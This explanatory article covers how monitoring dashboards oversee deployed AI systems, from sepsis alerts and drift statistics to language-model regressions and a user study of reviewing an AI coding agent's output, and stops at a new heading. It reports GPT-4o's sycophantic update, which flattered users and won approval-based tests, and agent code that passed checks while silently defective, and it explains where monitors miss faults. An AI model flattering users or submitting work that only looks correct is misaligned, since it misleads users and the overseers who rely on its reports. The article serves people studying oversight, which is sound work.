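# How effective monitoring dashboards are for overseeing deployed AI systems

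## What is a monitoring dashboard for an AI system, and what would make it effective?

A monitoring dashboard is a screen that uses continuously collected data to summarise how a deployed AI system is behaving. A deployed AI system is an AI model in real use, together with the software and procedures around it. It may compute risk scores for hospital patients, answer customers' questions, or act as an AI agent, which carries out a task through a series of actions such as running code or using websites. Organisations monitor these systems because a model that passed controlled tests before release can behave differently with real users. The practice is older than modern AI. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), recounts that software engineers were converging by 2008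 on automated quality checks throughout a program's life, and that machine-learning teams later adapted the idea.

### A sepsis score in two emergency departments

Sepsis is a dysregulated response to infection that kills about 11 million people a year, and treatment works better the earlier it starts. In December 2022, the University of California San Diego began using a deep-learning model called COMPOSER in two emergency departments. Every hour, the software uses each patient's vital signs, laboratory values, medications and medical history to compute the risk that sepsis will begin within four hours. If the score passes a threshold, an alert appears when a nurse opens the patient's chart, along with the model's main reasons. An alert is a message sent when a metric or a record meets a preset condition. The nurse can answer that there is no sign of infection, that treatment is under way,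 or that they will notify a physician immediately. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care and survival* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) reports about 235 alerts a month, or 1.65 per nurse, of which nurses left only 5.9% unanswered.

The team also built a data-quality dashboard for the model itself. It compares the median of every input with upper and lower limits set from the training data. A median outside its limits may mean that a data feed has broken or that the patient population has changed. The team also checks two performance measures biweekly: sensitivity, the share of true sepsis cases that the model flags, and positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are correct. A plan written in advance calls for retraining if performance drops below set thresholds, which had not happened by the time of publication.

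Both screens draw on the log, the stored record of the system's individual inputs, outputs and actions. A metric is a number computed from many log records, such as an error rate or a median. Sensitivity and positive predictive value also require ground truth, the correct answer or real outcome against which someone can check an output. This can be slow to arrive. For the widely used sepsis score of the records company Epic, *Validation is not enough* puts the delay at days to weeks, since the diagnosis depends on coding or chart review. Missing data, alert rates and staff acknowledgements are available sooner and can point to drift, a change over time in the data a model receives or in how those data relate to the outcome it predicts. According to *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), software can look for problems by comparing current accuracy with a baseline when ground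 truth is available, or the current spread of outputs with an earlier one when it is not.

Different people need different screens. In mid-2025, researchers from computer science, psychology, philosophy and law met at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science seminars, to work out what human oversight of AI requires. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), the paper that followed, discusses the case of a tool that checks head CT scans for bleeding.

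| Who watches | What they see | When | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist using the tool | Flags, confidence scores and heat maps for one patient's scan | Continuously, during the work | Ignore or override the output, get a second opinion |
| Senior radiologists, safety staff and system designers | Alert rates, clusters of overrides, incident reports, processing times | Weekly or monthly, and after incidents | Recalibrate or retrain the model, restrict or suspend its use |
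| Compliance officers and regulators | Audit trails, compliance reports, adverse events | At periodic audits, and after serious incidents | Order retraining, restrict or withdraw the tool |

Managers in this scheme act either as a clinical lead, who can suspend the tool for some conditions, or as a governance committee, which can limit it to certain patient groups. The case is a design exercise by specialists and does not describe any one hospital. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI) reports that some real organisations use a simpler division, in which a clinical lead, a data scientist and an IT professional jointly own each model.

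### One output, or many over time

The radiologist in the table reviews single outputs, while the safety staff watch the system's behaviour over time. Much confusion about dashboards comes from treating these as the same activity, although they catch different faults.

In Gaube and colleagues' hiring example, an AI system transcribes recorded job interviews and scores each applicant's fit from 0 to 100 percent. Poor audio causes transcription errors, which are more frequent when the applicant's first language is not English and can lower the score. A hiring manager who is warned about bad audio can set aside that applicant's score and judge the interview directly. But to find out whether the system marks down a whole group, a technician has to compare scores across many applicants.

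An average can stay steady while one patient gets a dangerous answer, and a weekly chart comes too late to help that patient. Some tools therefore attach warnings to individual cases. A policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) describes one that estimates how uncertain a model's brain-bleed prediction is for each scan, so that the clinician knows when to look more closely.

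At Stanford Health Care, a large language model reads clinical notes and recommends whether a patient should see a specialist, citing evidence from the chart. A clinician agrees or disagrees, and the hospital stores the decision. In the talk *Trust but verify*, Keyes (2025), one of the hospital's data scientists, explains that the team tracks the rate of disagreement. A rise suggests that documentation habits have changed or that the model's instructions need adjusting. This is a sensible signal that takes little effort to collect, but clinicians can agree with a wrong recommendation. Disagreement would also fall if they stopped reading the recommendations closely, which would look like improvement on a chart.

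The choice of metric matters as much as the choice of level. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, evaluated the second version of Epic's sepsis model on 31,951 hospitalisations in two ways. They measured the AUC, the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen case with sepsis above one without; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUC was 0.86 when they used only each patient's highest score before onset, which is the usual method, but 0.62 when they used every score the model had produced. Positive predictive value fell from 14.5% to 4%, or about 24 false positives for each true one. A dashboard with only the first set of figures would give a manager little idea of how many false alarms ward staff were getting. A hospital also can't rely on another hospital's figures. *Multicenter Prospective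 Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reports AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92 for the same version, depending on the site.

An overseer who doubts a summary figure can check the individual records behind it. Dashboards can support this through drill-down, which opens the records within the dashboard, or raw-data export, which usually sends them to a spreadsheet, notebook or other analysis tool.

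### From a recorded fault to an action

Gaube and colleagues define human oversight as a deliberate activity, done "with the goal of sufficiently mitigating risks" of using AI for a particular task. People monitor the system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law indicates that they should. Technology may support them, and several people or organisations may share the work. Oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harms less likely and less severe. An overseer is anyone whose job includes watching the system, with the ability and authority to correct, limit or stop it, and a dashboard is at most one of the tools they use.

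A monitoring dashboard can prevent a harm only if the system records the fault and the display shows it. Someone must then look at the display, recognise the fault, have the authority to act, and act in time.

Monitoring can fail for lack of records. Rao and colleagues note that employees use AI services through personal accounts, which leaves the employer unaware of who is using what. Where records do exist, aggregating them can mask clinically meaningful errors, a problem Gaube and colleagues list among the failure modes of performance dashboards. Sometimes nobody monitors the system at all. A clinical informatics chief interviewed for *Managing a "responsibility vacuum" in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* recalled that about five years earlier "we weren't monitoring anything", and that the first remedy was an annual check.

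Alert fatigue, the tendency to ignore alerts after many have proved false or unimportant, makes it harder for overseers to recognize problems. Earlier work had found a positive predictive value of 20.1% at COMPOSER's threshold, so roughly four alerts in five would be false. Nurses kept responding to them, probably in part because each nurse received fewer than two a month. In *Challenges of Human Oversight*, the Dagstuhl seminar report by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, a working group on hiring systems listed clarity about what overseers are allowed to do as a requirement, alongside dashboards and reliable alerts. Timing also matters, because even a good monthly review can only help patients treated after it.

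Weak links multiply. Suppose that overseers always have the authority to act, and that each of the other five conditions holds for 80% of faults. The share of faults that ends in timely action is then

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33.

Perfecting one of the five links, for example by redesigning the display, raises the figure from 33% to 41%. If someone has the authority to change the system or switch it off only 80% of the time, the 33% drops to 26%. If nobody has that authority, the figure is zero however good the display is.

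The calculation assumes that the links fail independently, though it also holds if each 80% counts only the faults that got past the earlier links. Real failures probably cluster. An understaffed night shift may fail to look, fail to recognise and fail to act, all on the same fault. The share of faults that lead to action could range from zero, if failures at the five links never coincided, to 80%, if they always did. The 80% itself is only illustrative. Slow faults give overseers more than one chance. With a 33% chance at each weekly review, a fault that persists for four weeks has about an 80% chance of leading to action, assuming that the reviews are independent. They won't be if the dashboard lacks the metric that would expose the fault, because then every review will miss it.

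Gaube and colleagues list five similar preconditions: the information is available, overseers detect it, they interpret it correctly, they are able to act, and an intervention is feasible. Langer and colleagues add that overseers also need fitting intentions. A person may see a fault and have permission to stop the system, but still let it run because their employer rewards speed. Gaube and colleagues warn that an organisation that makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means risks creating an illusion of control and making overseers convenient scapegoats when things go wrong.

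### What practitioners say is missing

The NIST report is the broadest survey of how practitioners see these problems. In April and May 2025 the institute's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three online workshops with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. It also reviewed 87 papers. Two reviewers then sorted the workshop statements by theme, and Rao and colleagues arrived at six categories of monitoring, each with its own question:

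- Functionality: does the system still work as intended?
- Operations: does the service stay consistent across its infrastructure?
- Human factors: are the outputs good, and is the system transparent to people?
- Security: can it withstand attack and misuse?
- Compliance: does it follow the relevant laws and directives?
- Large-scale impacts: does it promote human flourishing?

COMPOSER's data-quality dashboard falls almost entirely under functionality. Human factors took up a larger share of the workshop discussion than of the literature, and Rao and colleagues suggest that researchers may have neglected them.

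Practitioners told NIST that they lack trusted guidelines for methods and tools, and that it is often unclear what to measure. They also lack guidance on how to respond to what monitoring finds. One attendee did not know "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected". Another asked, "If anything is found, who can act on it?" These remarks are good evidence of what specialists find missing. But they come from notes rather than recordings, and from people who chose to attend a workshop on monitoring, so they are weak evidence of how many organisations have the same gaps.

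Part of the trouble may be how broadly "monitoring" is defined. Rao and colleagues count any type of measurement, which is reasonable for a survey, but under that definition an organisation can monitor diligently and never act on what it finds. *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025) describes a framework at Stanford Health Care built on a mandate to take specific actions when a system goes wrong. Each monitoring plan names the metrics, the review dates, the person responsible and the follow-up. The plans cover system integrity (whether the system is running and getting its data), performance (whether it is accurate) and impact (whether it still benefits clinicians and patients). *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of the field, likewise found monitoring more actionable where there was a way to correct problems and local staff could interpret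 the signals. Legal duties of oversight also favour linking monitoring to action.

### Existence, use and outcomes

People who call a dashboard a success may mean that it exists, that someone uses it, or that it improves outcomes. People often treat evidence of one as evidence of another.

*Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes a platform that monitors radiology AI tools at two sites of Britain's National Health Service. It tracks the tools' inputs and outputs, and how often clinicians agree with the outputs. Tests in simulated clinical environments showed that the platform works technically and operationally, but they could not show whether a busy department would act on the information it provides.

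For example, data scientists at Stanford run automated reports on ChatEHR, a system that lets clinicians ask questions about a patient's record. More than 4,000 clinicians had used it. Software splits the model's answers into separate claims, checks each against the patient's notes, and calculates the share that the notes don't support. Keyes describes one monthly report in which GPT-4o mini, an ageing model, had a far higher rate of unsupported claims than the two other models in use. The team therefore recommended dropping it. Keyes gives no figures on whether patients fared better as a result.

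After COMPOSER launched, 9.5% of sepsis patients died in hospital, compared with the 11.4% that Boussina and colleagues' statistical model predicted without it, a difference of about 22 lives in five months. The study was not randomised, and the drop was significant at only one of the two hospitals. More importantly, the result concerns the alert to nurses. The data-quality dashboard ran in the background and never led to a retraining, and the study did not compare the system with and without it. The dashboard may still have been worth having in case a problem arose.

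Evidence on outcomes is hard to collect. Langer and colleagues propose comparing an AI system's performance with and without oversight, and measuring how long problems take to resolve. IHI cautions that evaluating a model's effect on deaths or readmissions takes time, data integration and expertise that most health systems don't have the staff or money for. Counting dashboards or log-ins is easier, but log-in counts can overstate or understate how well people oversee a system. One overseer can open the dashboard every morning and miss a fault, while another who finds it by exporting the records hardly appears in the usage figures.

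## How does a dashboard detect a failing model, and which failures does it miss?

Faults in ordinary software are often easy to spot because the program crashes or returns an error message, but a failing model usually keeps producing answers in the right format. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) calls these silent failures, in which the system stays available while its accuracy, fairness or safety gets worse. Monitoring software has to infer them from statistics, usually by comparing recent records with older ones.

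### From log records to a warning

A hospital tool might read 400 chest X-rays a week and label each one normal or abnormal. For each scan, the log would record the patient's age, the scanner type, and the tool's score and label.

To turn this log into warnings, someone must first choose reference data that represent normal operation, such as the training data or records from the first months after launch. If the reference covers only the summer, normal winter data will look like a fault. If the software instead compares each week with the previous four, it may never detect a slow decline, because no week differs much from those just before it.

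The team then picks a statistic, and the software computes it for both periods. The simplest is the standardised difference:

d = (recent mean − reference mean) / standard deviation

If the average age has risen from 60 to 64 and ages have a standard deviation of 20 years, d is 0.2. Dividing by the standard deviation puts ages, blood pressures and model scores on the same scale. But d compares only the means. A hospital that starts admitting more children and more people over 90 could still have an average age of 60, and d would then be zero.

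The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test compares whole distributions. Its statistic is the largest gap between two cumulative curves:

D = largest value of |F_recent(x) − F_reference(x)|

Here F(x) is the share of records with a value of x or less. If 30% of the reference patients were 50 or younger, and 42% of the recent ones are, D is at least 0.12. The remaining step is to set a threshold. At the usual 5% level, the software flags a gap so large that chance alone would produce it only one time in twenty, which for reasonably large samples means

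D > 1.36 × √((n + m) / (n × m)),

where n and m are the numbers of records in the two periods. Shergadwala, Lakkaraju and Kenthapadi (2022), in *A Human-Centric Perspective on Model Monitoring*, name this test and the t-test, which compares means, as common ways to detect drift.

A control chart suits a metric that arrives week after week. The basic kind draws limits around the expected rate p:

p ± 3 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

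If the tool normally marks 10% of its 400 weekly scans as abnormal, the limits are 5.5% and 14.5%, and a week outside them triggers an alert. This is good at catching sudden breakdowns. But if the rate rises to 12% and stays there, most weeks will still fall inside the limits.

A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, is better at catching small, lasting changes because it carries evidence forward from one record to the next:

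new total = max(0, old total + w)

The weight w is positive when a record fits the suspected change and negative when it doesn't. An alert goes out when the total passes a limit. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, the radiology study at two NHS sites, used a version that adjusts for patients' age and sex. A regression model fitted to early scans estimated the probability that the AI tool would report a particular finding in a given patient, and the researchers looked for a doubling of the odds. For a patient with an expected probability of 10%, the standard formula adds ln(2/1.1) ≈ 0.60 to the total if the tool reports the finding and subtracts ln(1.1) ≈ 0.10 if it doesn't. While the tool behaves as expected, the total keeps falling back to zero. Once the odds have doubled, it rises by about 0.03 per scan on average, so it would take roughly a hundred scans to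 pass a limit of 3, say. For each finding, the researchers simulated 5,000 histories in which nothing had changed and set the actual limit so that only about 5% of them crossed it.

### How large a change deserves a warning

A 5% risk of a false alarm sounds low until a dashboard runs many tests. Suppose a model uses 126 input features and none of them has changed. Testing each at the 5% level will still yield

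126 × 0.05 ≈ 6

false flags at every check. If the features are independent, the chance of a check with no false flag at all is about 0.2%. A team that receives six empty warnings every Monday is on its way to alert fatigue. One standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each feature must pass a level of about 0.04%. That brings the risk of any false flag back down to 5% or less, but makes real changes harder to detect.

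Large systems have a different difficulty, which the correction does little to solve. With 80,000 records on each side, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov threshold is

1.36 × √(160,000 / 6,400,000,000) ≈ 0.0068.

A gap of about 0.7 percentage points between the two curves is therefore statistically significant. If ages follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 years, a gap of that size means patients are about four months older on average. The change is probably real, but few models would perform worse because of it. Correcting for 126 features raises the threshold only to about one percentage point. A small clinic with 200 records on each side has the opposite problem, because the software doesn't flag a gap until it reaches nearly 14 points.

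A significance test measures how sure one can be that something changed, which depends heavily on the amount of data. Whether the change matters depends on its size, so it makes sense to set the threshold on d or D itself, ideally at a level of change that has reduced accuracy before. Confidence intervals, which Shergadwala and colleagues report are often used in practice, help because they show both the size of a change and its uncertainty.

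The FAMOS results illustrate how much drift detection depends on the threshold. The researchers drew a separate chart for each combination of finding, AI tool and direction of change, and each chart had a 5% risk of a false alarm. Four charts signalled drift. One tool was reporting a type of lung opacity more often than expected and two abnormalities of the aorta less often, and the other was reporting masses in the middle of the chest more often than expected. The researchers did not correct for the number of charts, and they acknowledge that some of these signals may be due to chance.

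To check the images, the researchers used software to convert each of 898 X-rays into a list of numbers, measured how far each lay from the average scan, and flagged 78 as outliers. Most of these had real problems or peculiarities, such as poor positioning, implants or image artefacts, so the flags were a good guide to which scans someone should look at. But the researchers had set the threshold near the 90th percentile of the same scans. If the threshold is set this way for every batch, the method will flag a little under a tenth of the scans whatever their quality, so the number of outliers can't show whether image quality is getting worse. Detecting a decline requires a fixed threshold based on scans from an earlier period.

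### What has changed: the inputs, the outcomes or the link between them

Statisticians distinguish three types of drift. Here, x stands for the inputs, such as a patient's age and test results, and y stands for the true outcome.

| Type of drift | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The mix of inputs, P(x) | The chance of each outcome for a given input, P(y given x) | A hospital opens a geriatric ward, so its patients are older |
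| Prior probability shift | How common each outcome is, P(y) | What cases with a given outcome look like, P(x given y) | In flu season more patients have flu, with the usual symptoms |
| Concept drift | The chance of each outcome for a given input, P(y given x) | Possibly the mix of inputs | Interest rates rise, and borrowers who would once have repaid now default |

Usage of the term "prior probability shift" varies. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) applies it to changes in the model's predictions, which teams can see at once, whereas the true outcomes may not be available yet. A broken sensor, for example, can change the predictions while the outcomes stay the same.

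Covariate shift, a change in the distribution of a model's inputs, is the easiest kind of shift to detect and often the least informative. If the patient population gets older, a model that is just as accurate for older patients will perform as well as before, but one that saw hardly any in training may become much less accurate. The test for covariate shift gives the same result in both cases.

Prior probability shift, a change in how common a condition is, can change how often a model's warnings are correct even if the model treats each patient the same way. Suppose a sepsis model flags 80% of the patients who have sepsis and 10% of those who don't. If 10% of patients have sepsis, 47% of its flags are correct, but if only 2% have it, the figure drops to 14%. A dashboard without outcomes would show the share of flagged patients falling from 17% to 11%, which a manager might well mistake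 for an improvement.

Pure concept drift doesn't change the mix of inputs or predictions. The model is a fixed rule that turns inputs into scores, so the same mix of inputs produces the same mix of scores. In the lending example, the same kinds of people apply and get the same scores as last year, so every drift chart stays flat while losses grow. Better statistics on the inputs and scores won't reveal the problem, so the lender has to know who defaulted.

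### When the right answer comes late or never comes

A lender may wait most of two years to learn whether its model was right about a two-year loan. In the meantime, teams monitor substitutes for the model's accuracy. One of the 13 practitioners whom Shergadwala and colleagues interviewed was interested in "prediction drift as a proxy for model performance". This proxy is useful for catching broken data feeds, which tend to distort the predictions. It misses concept drift, for the reason above, and it can raise a false alarm when conditions change and the model's predictions correctly change with them.

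Waiting doesn't always solve the problem, because a system's own actions can change the outcomes. *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem, drawing on seven focus groups with 37 practitioners from banking, financial technology, industrial technology and e-commerce. One of its examples is early care for patients at risk of readmission. Suppose a model flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would return to hospital without help. Nurses call all 100 and prevent half of the readmissions. The log now shows 20 readmissions among 100 flags, so the model seems to have been right 20% of the time when the true figure was 40%, and the measured figure would fall further if the nurses prevented more readmissions. A new model trained on these records would learn that such patients are at low risk.

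Some of the teams used holdout groups to deal with this. A holdout group is a small portion of cases where the model makes a prediction but nobody acts on it, so the outcomes show what would have happened without intervention. Other teams couldn't do this because of regulation or the cost to the business, and in the hospital example it would mean withholding a call from people who need it. A holdout also has to be reasonably large, since with 200 flagged cases, an estimate of 40% has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points either way. One team instead asked affected customers whether the system's intervention had been appropriate.

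The FAMOS simulation used readers' agreement with the AI in place of ground truth. Two commercial AI tools processed chest X-rays taken before September 2024, and four readers at each site reviewed the results in a purpose-built tool. Over three months, each reader judged 180 scans in ten sessions of 18, and could accept an output only if every finding in it was right.

At the first site, agreement started at 72% and showed no upward trend. At the second, it started at about 70%, and the odds of agreement rose by roughly 8% with each session, which takes the rate above 80% by the tenth session. The increase was statistically significant for the group, but no reader crossed the limits on their own control chart. One reader was moving towards the upper limit, and another was agreeing less and less.

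The trend is ambiguous, like the disagreement rate at Stanford Health Care. The readers may have learned when the tool was reliable, or they may have stopped checking it. The researchers acknowledge that they could not tell which without ground truth. Tiredness is a plausible explanation, because the readers at the second site were trainee radiologists who fitted the reviews around clinical duties and on-call work, while those at the first were experienced radiographers with dedicated sessions. The metric still seems worthwhile as a prompt to have a specialist independently read a few dozen scans.

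Some of the study's already limited evidence was lost because the platform kept raw data on inputs and AI outputs for only 30 days, and the researchers extracted the second site's data after that. A hospital investigating a two-month-old complaint would also have found the raw data gone.

### What an average conceals

Plenty of labelled cases are no guarantee either. Suppose a model is 95% accurate for everyone, and accuracy then drops to 70% for a group that makes up 4% of cases, perhaps because one clinic has bought a new scanner. The overall figure becomes

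0.96 × 95% + 0.04 × 70% = 94%.

With 1,000 labelled cases, the margin of error around 95% is about 1.4 points, so a one-point drop could be due to chance. The team would need about 3,900 labelled cases to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop that small.

But the first 1,000 scans already contain the evidence. About 40 of them come from the affected group, and the model gets about 28 of those right, down from about 38. Chance almost never produces a drop that large. The team would see it immediately if it charted the group separately, but that requires the log to record which clinic each scan came from and someone to think of splitting the data by clinic.

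Splitting the cases into more groups adds more tests, which brings back the false flags, and it leaves little data in the small groups. A group with 0.4% of cases would contribute only four of the 1,000, too few to judge much about the model's performance on that group from one or two errors.

In four of Leest and colleagues' seven sessions, teams tracked subgroups, usually by country, market or customer type. One team had noticed a shift in its model's predictions and found more false positives in some groups and more false negatives in others. Opposite changes like these can cancel out in the overall share of positive predictions. Every group had shifted, but in different ways, which suggested a fault inside the system. The team traced it to an outage in a service that supplied its data.

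### Why teams struggle to interpret what they record

In six of the seven focus groups, teams tracked the model's predictions and used them as a general sign of trouble. Teams in five groups tracked the inputs at the moment the model used them, and teams in four tracked the actions taken in response to the predictions. Teams in four groups also tracked outcomes, such as sales or prevented losses, but often found them hard to link to any particular change in the model.

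Teams struggled to tell a fault from an ordinary fluctuation. A practitioner at a financial technology company explained that it is easy to see metrics move, but "they naturally go up or down". A public holiday or an advertising campaign can shift the data as much as a broken feed. To find the cause, teams asked business analysts who follow the market, and they had to ask again for each alert because nobody kept a systematic record of outside events. Retraining a model automatically, without finding the cause, is risky. One team's model had adapted to a temporary event in its training data, and its performance fell when the pattern disappeared.

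Most faults came from the data, and many began in systems that belonged to another team. Practitioners in one session discovered after a few months that a filter had been excluding a quarter of their data. Another team spent two weeks tracing a rise in false positives to a configuration change where source data entered the system. The team said its monitoring kept a history of configuration versions but did not automatically match the changes with shifts in the charts.

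Teams had found partial remedies. One was to treat a shift as important only when several signals moved together, such as a rise in missing values for a feature and a change in the predictions. This reduces false alarms but also misses more faults. If two independent signals each give a false alarm in 5% of weeks, both will do so in only 0.25% of weeks. If each signal would catch 80% of faults, requiring both catches only 64%. Real signals are rarely independent, so the gain and the loss will usually both be smaller.

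Other teams wrote explicit rules based on what they knew about the world. One expected its model to give a positive prediction in about 5% of cases and would treat a jump to 20% as a clear sign of trouble in either the population or the model. Such rules are easy to compute and explain, which may make them more useful for the effort involved than a more sophisticated drift test. Many checks remained informal, however. One practitioner said, "Our colleagues are our monitoring tool," and the team heard from them whenever an output looked odd.

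Leest and colleagues relied on what participants told them and did not inspect dashboards, alert settings or incident records, so the study is better evidence of what frustrates practitioners than of how many faults they miss. Little research fills that gap. In a November 2026 review, Naveed and colleagues examined 94 academic and industry sources, 78 of which presented a monitoring method or tool. Of those 78, 45 contained no formal evaluation, 24 tested the method offline or under controlled conditions, and only nine evaluated it in live use. A method that detects artificial drift in a stored dataset may still produce more false alarms than a real team can handle. Most methods concentrated on the model's inputs and outputs, and none covered the whole system from raw data to business result. The review found the evidence especially thin for generative AI, where much of it consists of vendors'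 claims.

### Language models that got worse while the metrics looked sound

A language model's answer can be accurate and still be unhelpful, rude or too flattering, so there is no single error rate to chart. According to Naveed and colleagues, teams instead monitor properties such as relevance, toxicity and faithfulness to source documents. For AI agents they also need the full sequence of steps, because an agent can reach a correct final answer after going through pointless loops or taking an unsafe action. Companies commonly also use evaluations (fixed sets of test questions) and A/B tests, which give a new version to a small share of users and compare their reactions with everyone else's.

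In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the evaluations generally looked good and that users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers had felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no evaluation for sycophancy in its release process and released the update because of the positive evaluation and A/B test results.

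The A/B tests were a weak check because they counted users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI had added the same kind of ratings to the model's training rewards. A model that has learned to win approval will do well on a measure of approval. Monitoring after the release worked better. The rollout finished on a Friday, and by Sunday early usage and user feedback had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night and began a full rollback on Monday.

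OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a strange but mostly harmless failure that took months to explain. Successive models used more and more metaphors about goblins and gremlins, and no evaluation caught this because none counted them. In November 2025, after users complained that GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar, a safety researcher asked colleagues to include the creatures in a check of verbal habits. They found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175%, which did not look alarming at the time. The company found the cause only when it later split the data by personality setting. A setting called "Nerdy" produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, a rate per response nearly 80 times that of all other traffic. Training for this setting had rewarded creature metaphors, and the habit had spread to responses that didn't use the setting.

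Anthropic's problems in the late summer of 2025 resemble the subgroup example more closely. *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three overlapping bugs in the systems that run Anthropic's Claude models. One of them, introduced on 5 August, sent requests to servers configured for much longer inputs. At first it affected 0.8% of requests to the model Sonnet 4. Even if all of those requests had failed, the overall success rate would have fallen by less than a percentage point. But a user whose request had gone to the wrong server was likely to be sent there again, so the bug affected the same people repeatedly. On 29 August a routine change in how the company distributed traffic sent many more requests to the wrong servers, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, the bug affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September.

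Anthropic's evaluations missed the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company also admits it relied too much on noisy evaluations. Three bugs caused different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints looked like random variation. Among other changes, Anthropic promised more sensitive tests and continuous evaluation on the systems that serve real users.

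OpenAI's coding agent Codex had a similar problem that autumn. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that users said Codex had declined, while the main product metrics showed no immediate sign of it. A week of full-time investigation found no single large cause, but it did find slightly worse performance on some older hardware and a bug that made the model switch languages mid-answer in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. The average delay had been improving, but in some sessions the model kept retrying tasks with ever longer time limits. Some of the apparent decline may also have come from people using Codex differently, as more sessions had grown so long that the software had to summarise and clear the conversation, which lowers accuracy.

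Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026) traces a month of complaints about its coding tool to three changes that affected different users at different times. The company had lowered the default amount of reasoning to reduce delays. A bug then made Claude discard its earlier reasoning at every turn once a session had been idle for more than an hour. Finally, an instruction to keep answers short reduced the quality of the code. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no drop in any evaluation from that instruction, but when engineers ran a broader set of tests during the investigation, one showed a 3% drop.

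Metrics collected from a test version can be accurate but describe a system that no customer uses. Anthropic's engineers had trouble reproducing the idle-session bug because an internal experiment and an unrelated display change hid it in most of their own sessions. Anthropic has since said that more of its staff will use the exact public version. OpenAI had moved its employees to the customers' setup during the Codex investigation.

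These are the companies' own accounts, and they mostly concern faults that users had already noticed. A fault that a dashboard catches within an hour rarely leads to a public post-mortem, so nobody can estimate from these cases how often the metrics fail. The cases do show that well-funded engineering teams can miss a decline for weeks, and that different faults can cause another missed decline seven months after a company has promised better tests.

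Complaints became much more useful when engineers could connect them to individual records. During the Codex investigation, OpenAI expanded its feedback command so that staff could trace a reported conversation to the hardware that had processed it, and they were soon sorting through more than 100 reports a day. This was harder for Anthropic in 2025 because, to protect customers, its privacy rules restrict engineers' access to conversations, especially those that users haven't submitted as feedback. So engineers could see complaints rising but couldn't read many of the answers that had prompted them.

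## Do people who watch a monitoring interface notice the AI's errors?

People who read individual records can sometimes catch faults that the metrics miss. Experiments on this usually give people an AI agent's work, or a record of its steps, and count how many errors they find. This is closer to inspecting individual records through a dashboard than to reading weekly charts, so the results are only indirect evidence about dashboards of metrics.

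### Code that passed its checks

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people with at least basic Python skills to complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The screen showed the requirements, the code, the agent's replies and a panel for running the code on any input. The agent edited the file directly. Each solution had to pass automatic checks before participants could submit it, and the instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functionality.

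The agent's code was correct in two of the tasks. In another two it failed the checks, and a comment explained why. In the last two it passed the checks but had a silent defect, meaning that it broke a less obvious requirement or failed in an unusual case. For example, code meant to add up a member's charges ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Anyone who entered a charge and an equal refund would have seen that the balance was not zero.

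Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had results, or 39%. Few of the failures came from not checking at all:

| What happened with the 43 defects that participants did not fix | Cases |
|---|---|
| They relied on the compulsory checks alone | 6 |
| They made only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its code | 23 |
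| They tested a plausible risk that had nothing to do with the defect | 5 |
| They produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| They recognised the defect but did not manage to fix it | 4 |

In 35 of the 71 cases, participants produced the evidence that would have exposed a silent defect, so the paper's conclusion that they never did is too strong. But most of the failures happened before participants got that far.

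Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had succeeded. They rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 after 79% of their failures. In the first half of the session, their average rating was 4.12 after a failure and 4.30 after a success. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative. Sixteen people caught one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves almost a point more thorough on the one they caught.

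They also spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they succeeded and 5.8 on tasks where they failed, although some of the extra time must have gone into the repair. During successful tasks they spent a larger share of the time not typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Software that measures oversight by counting clicks and keystrokes would miss this. Eye movements and heart rate did not reliably indicate success.

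The share of silent defects that participants fixed rose from 28% to 51% after they learned, three tasks in, how their solutions had done. Every participant got this feedback, so some of the rise may be due to practice. A visible failure also seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people were in the second situation, so this evidence is weak. The overall success rate of 39% also depends on the defects used in the study, since success ranged from 8% on the hardest task to 75% on the billing task.

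### Clearer displays and misplaced confidence

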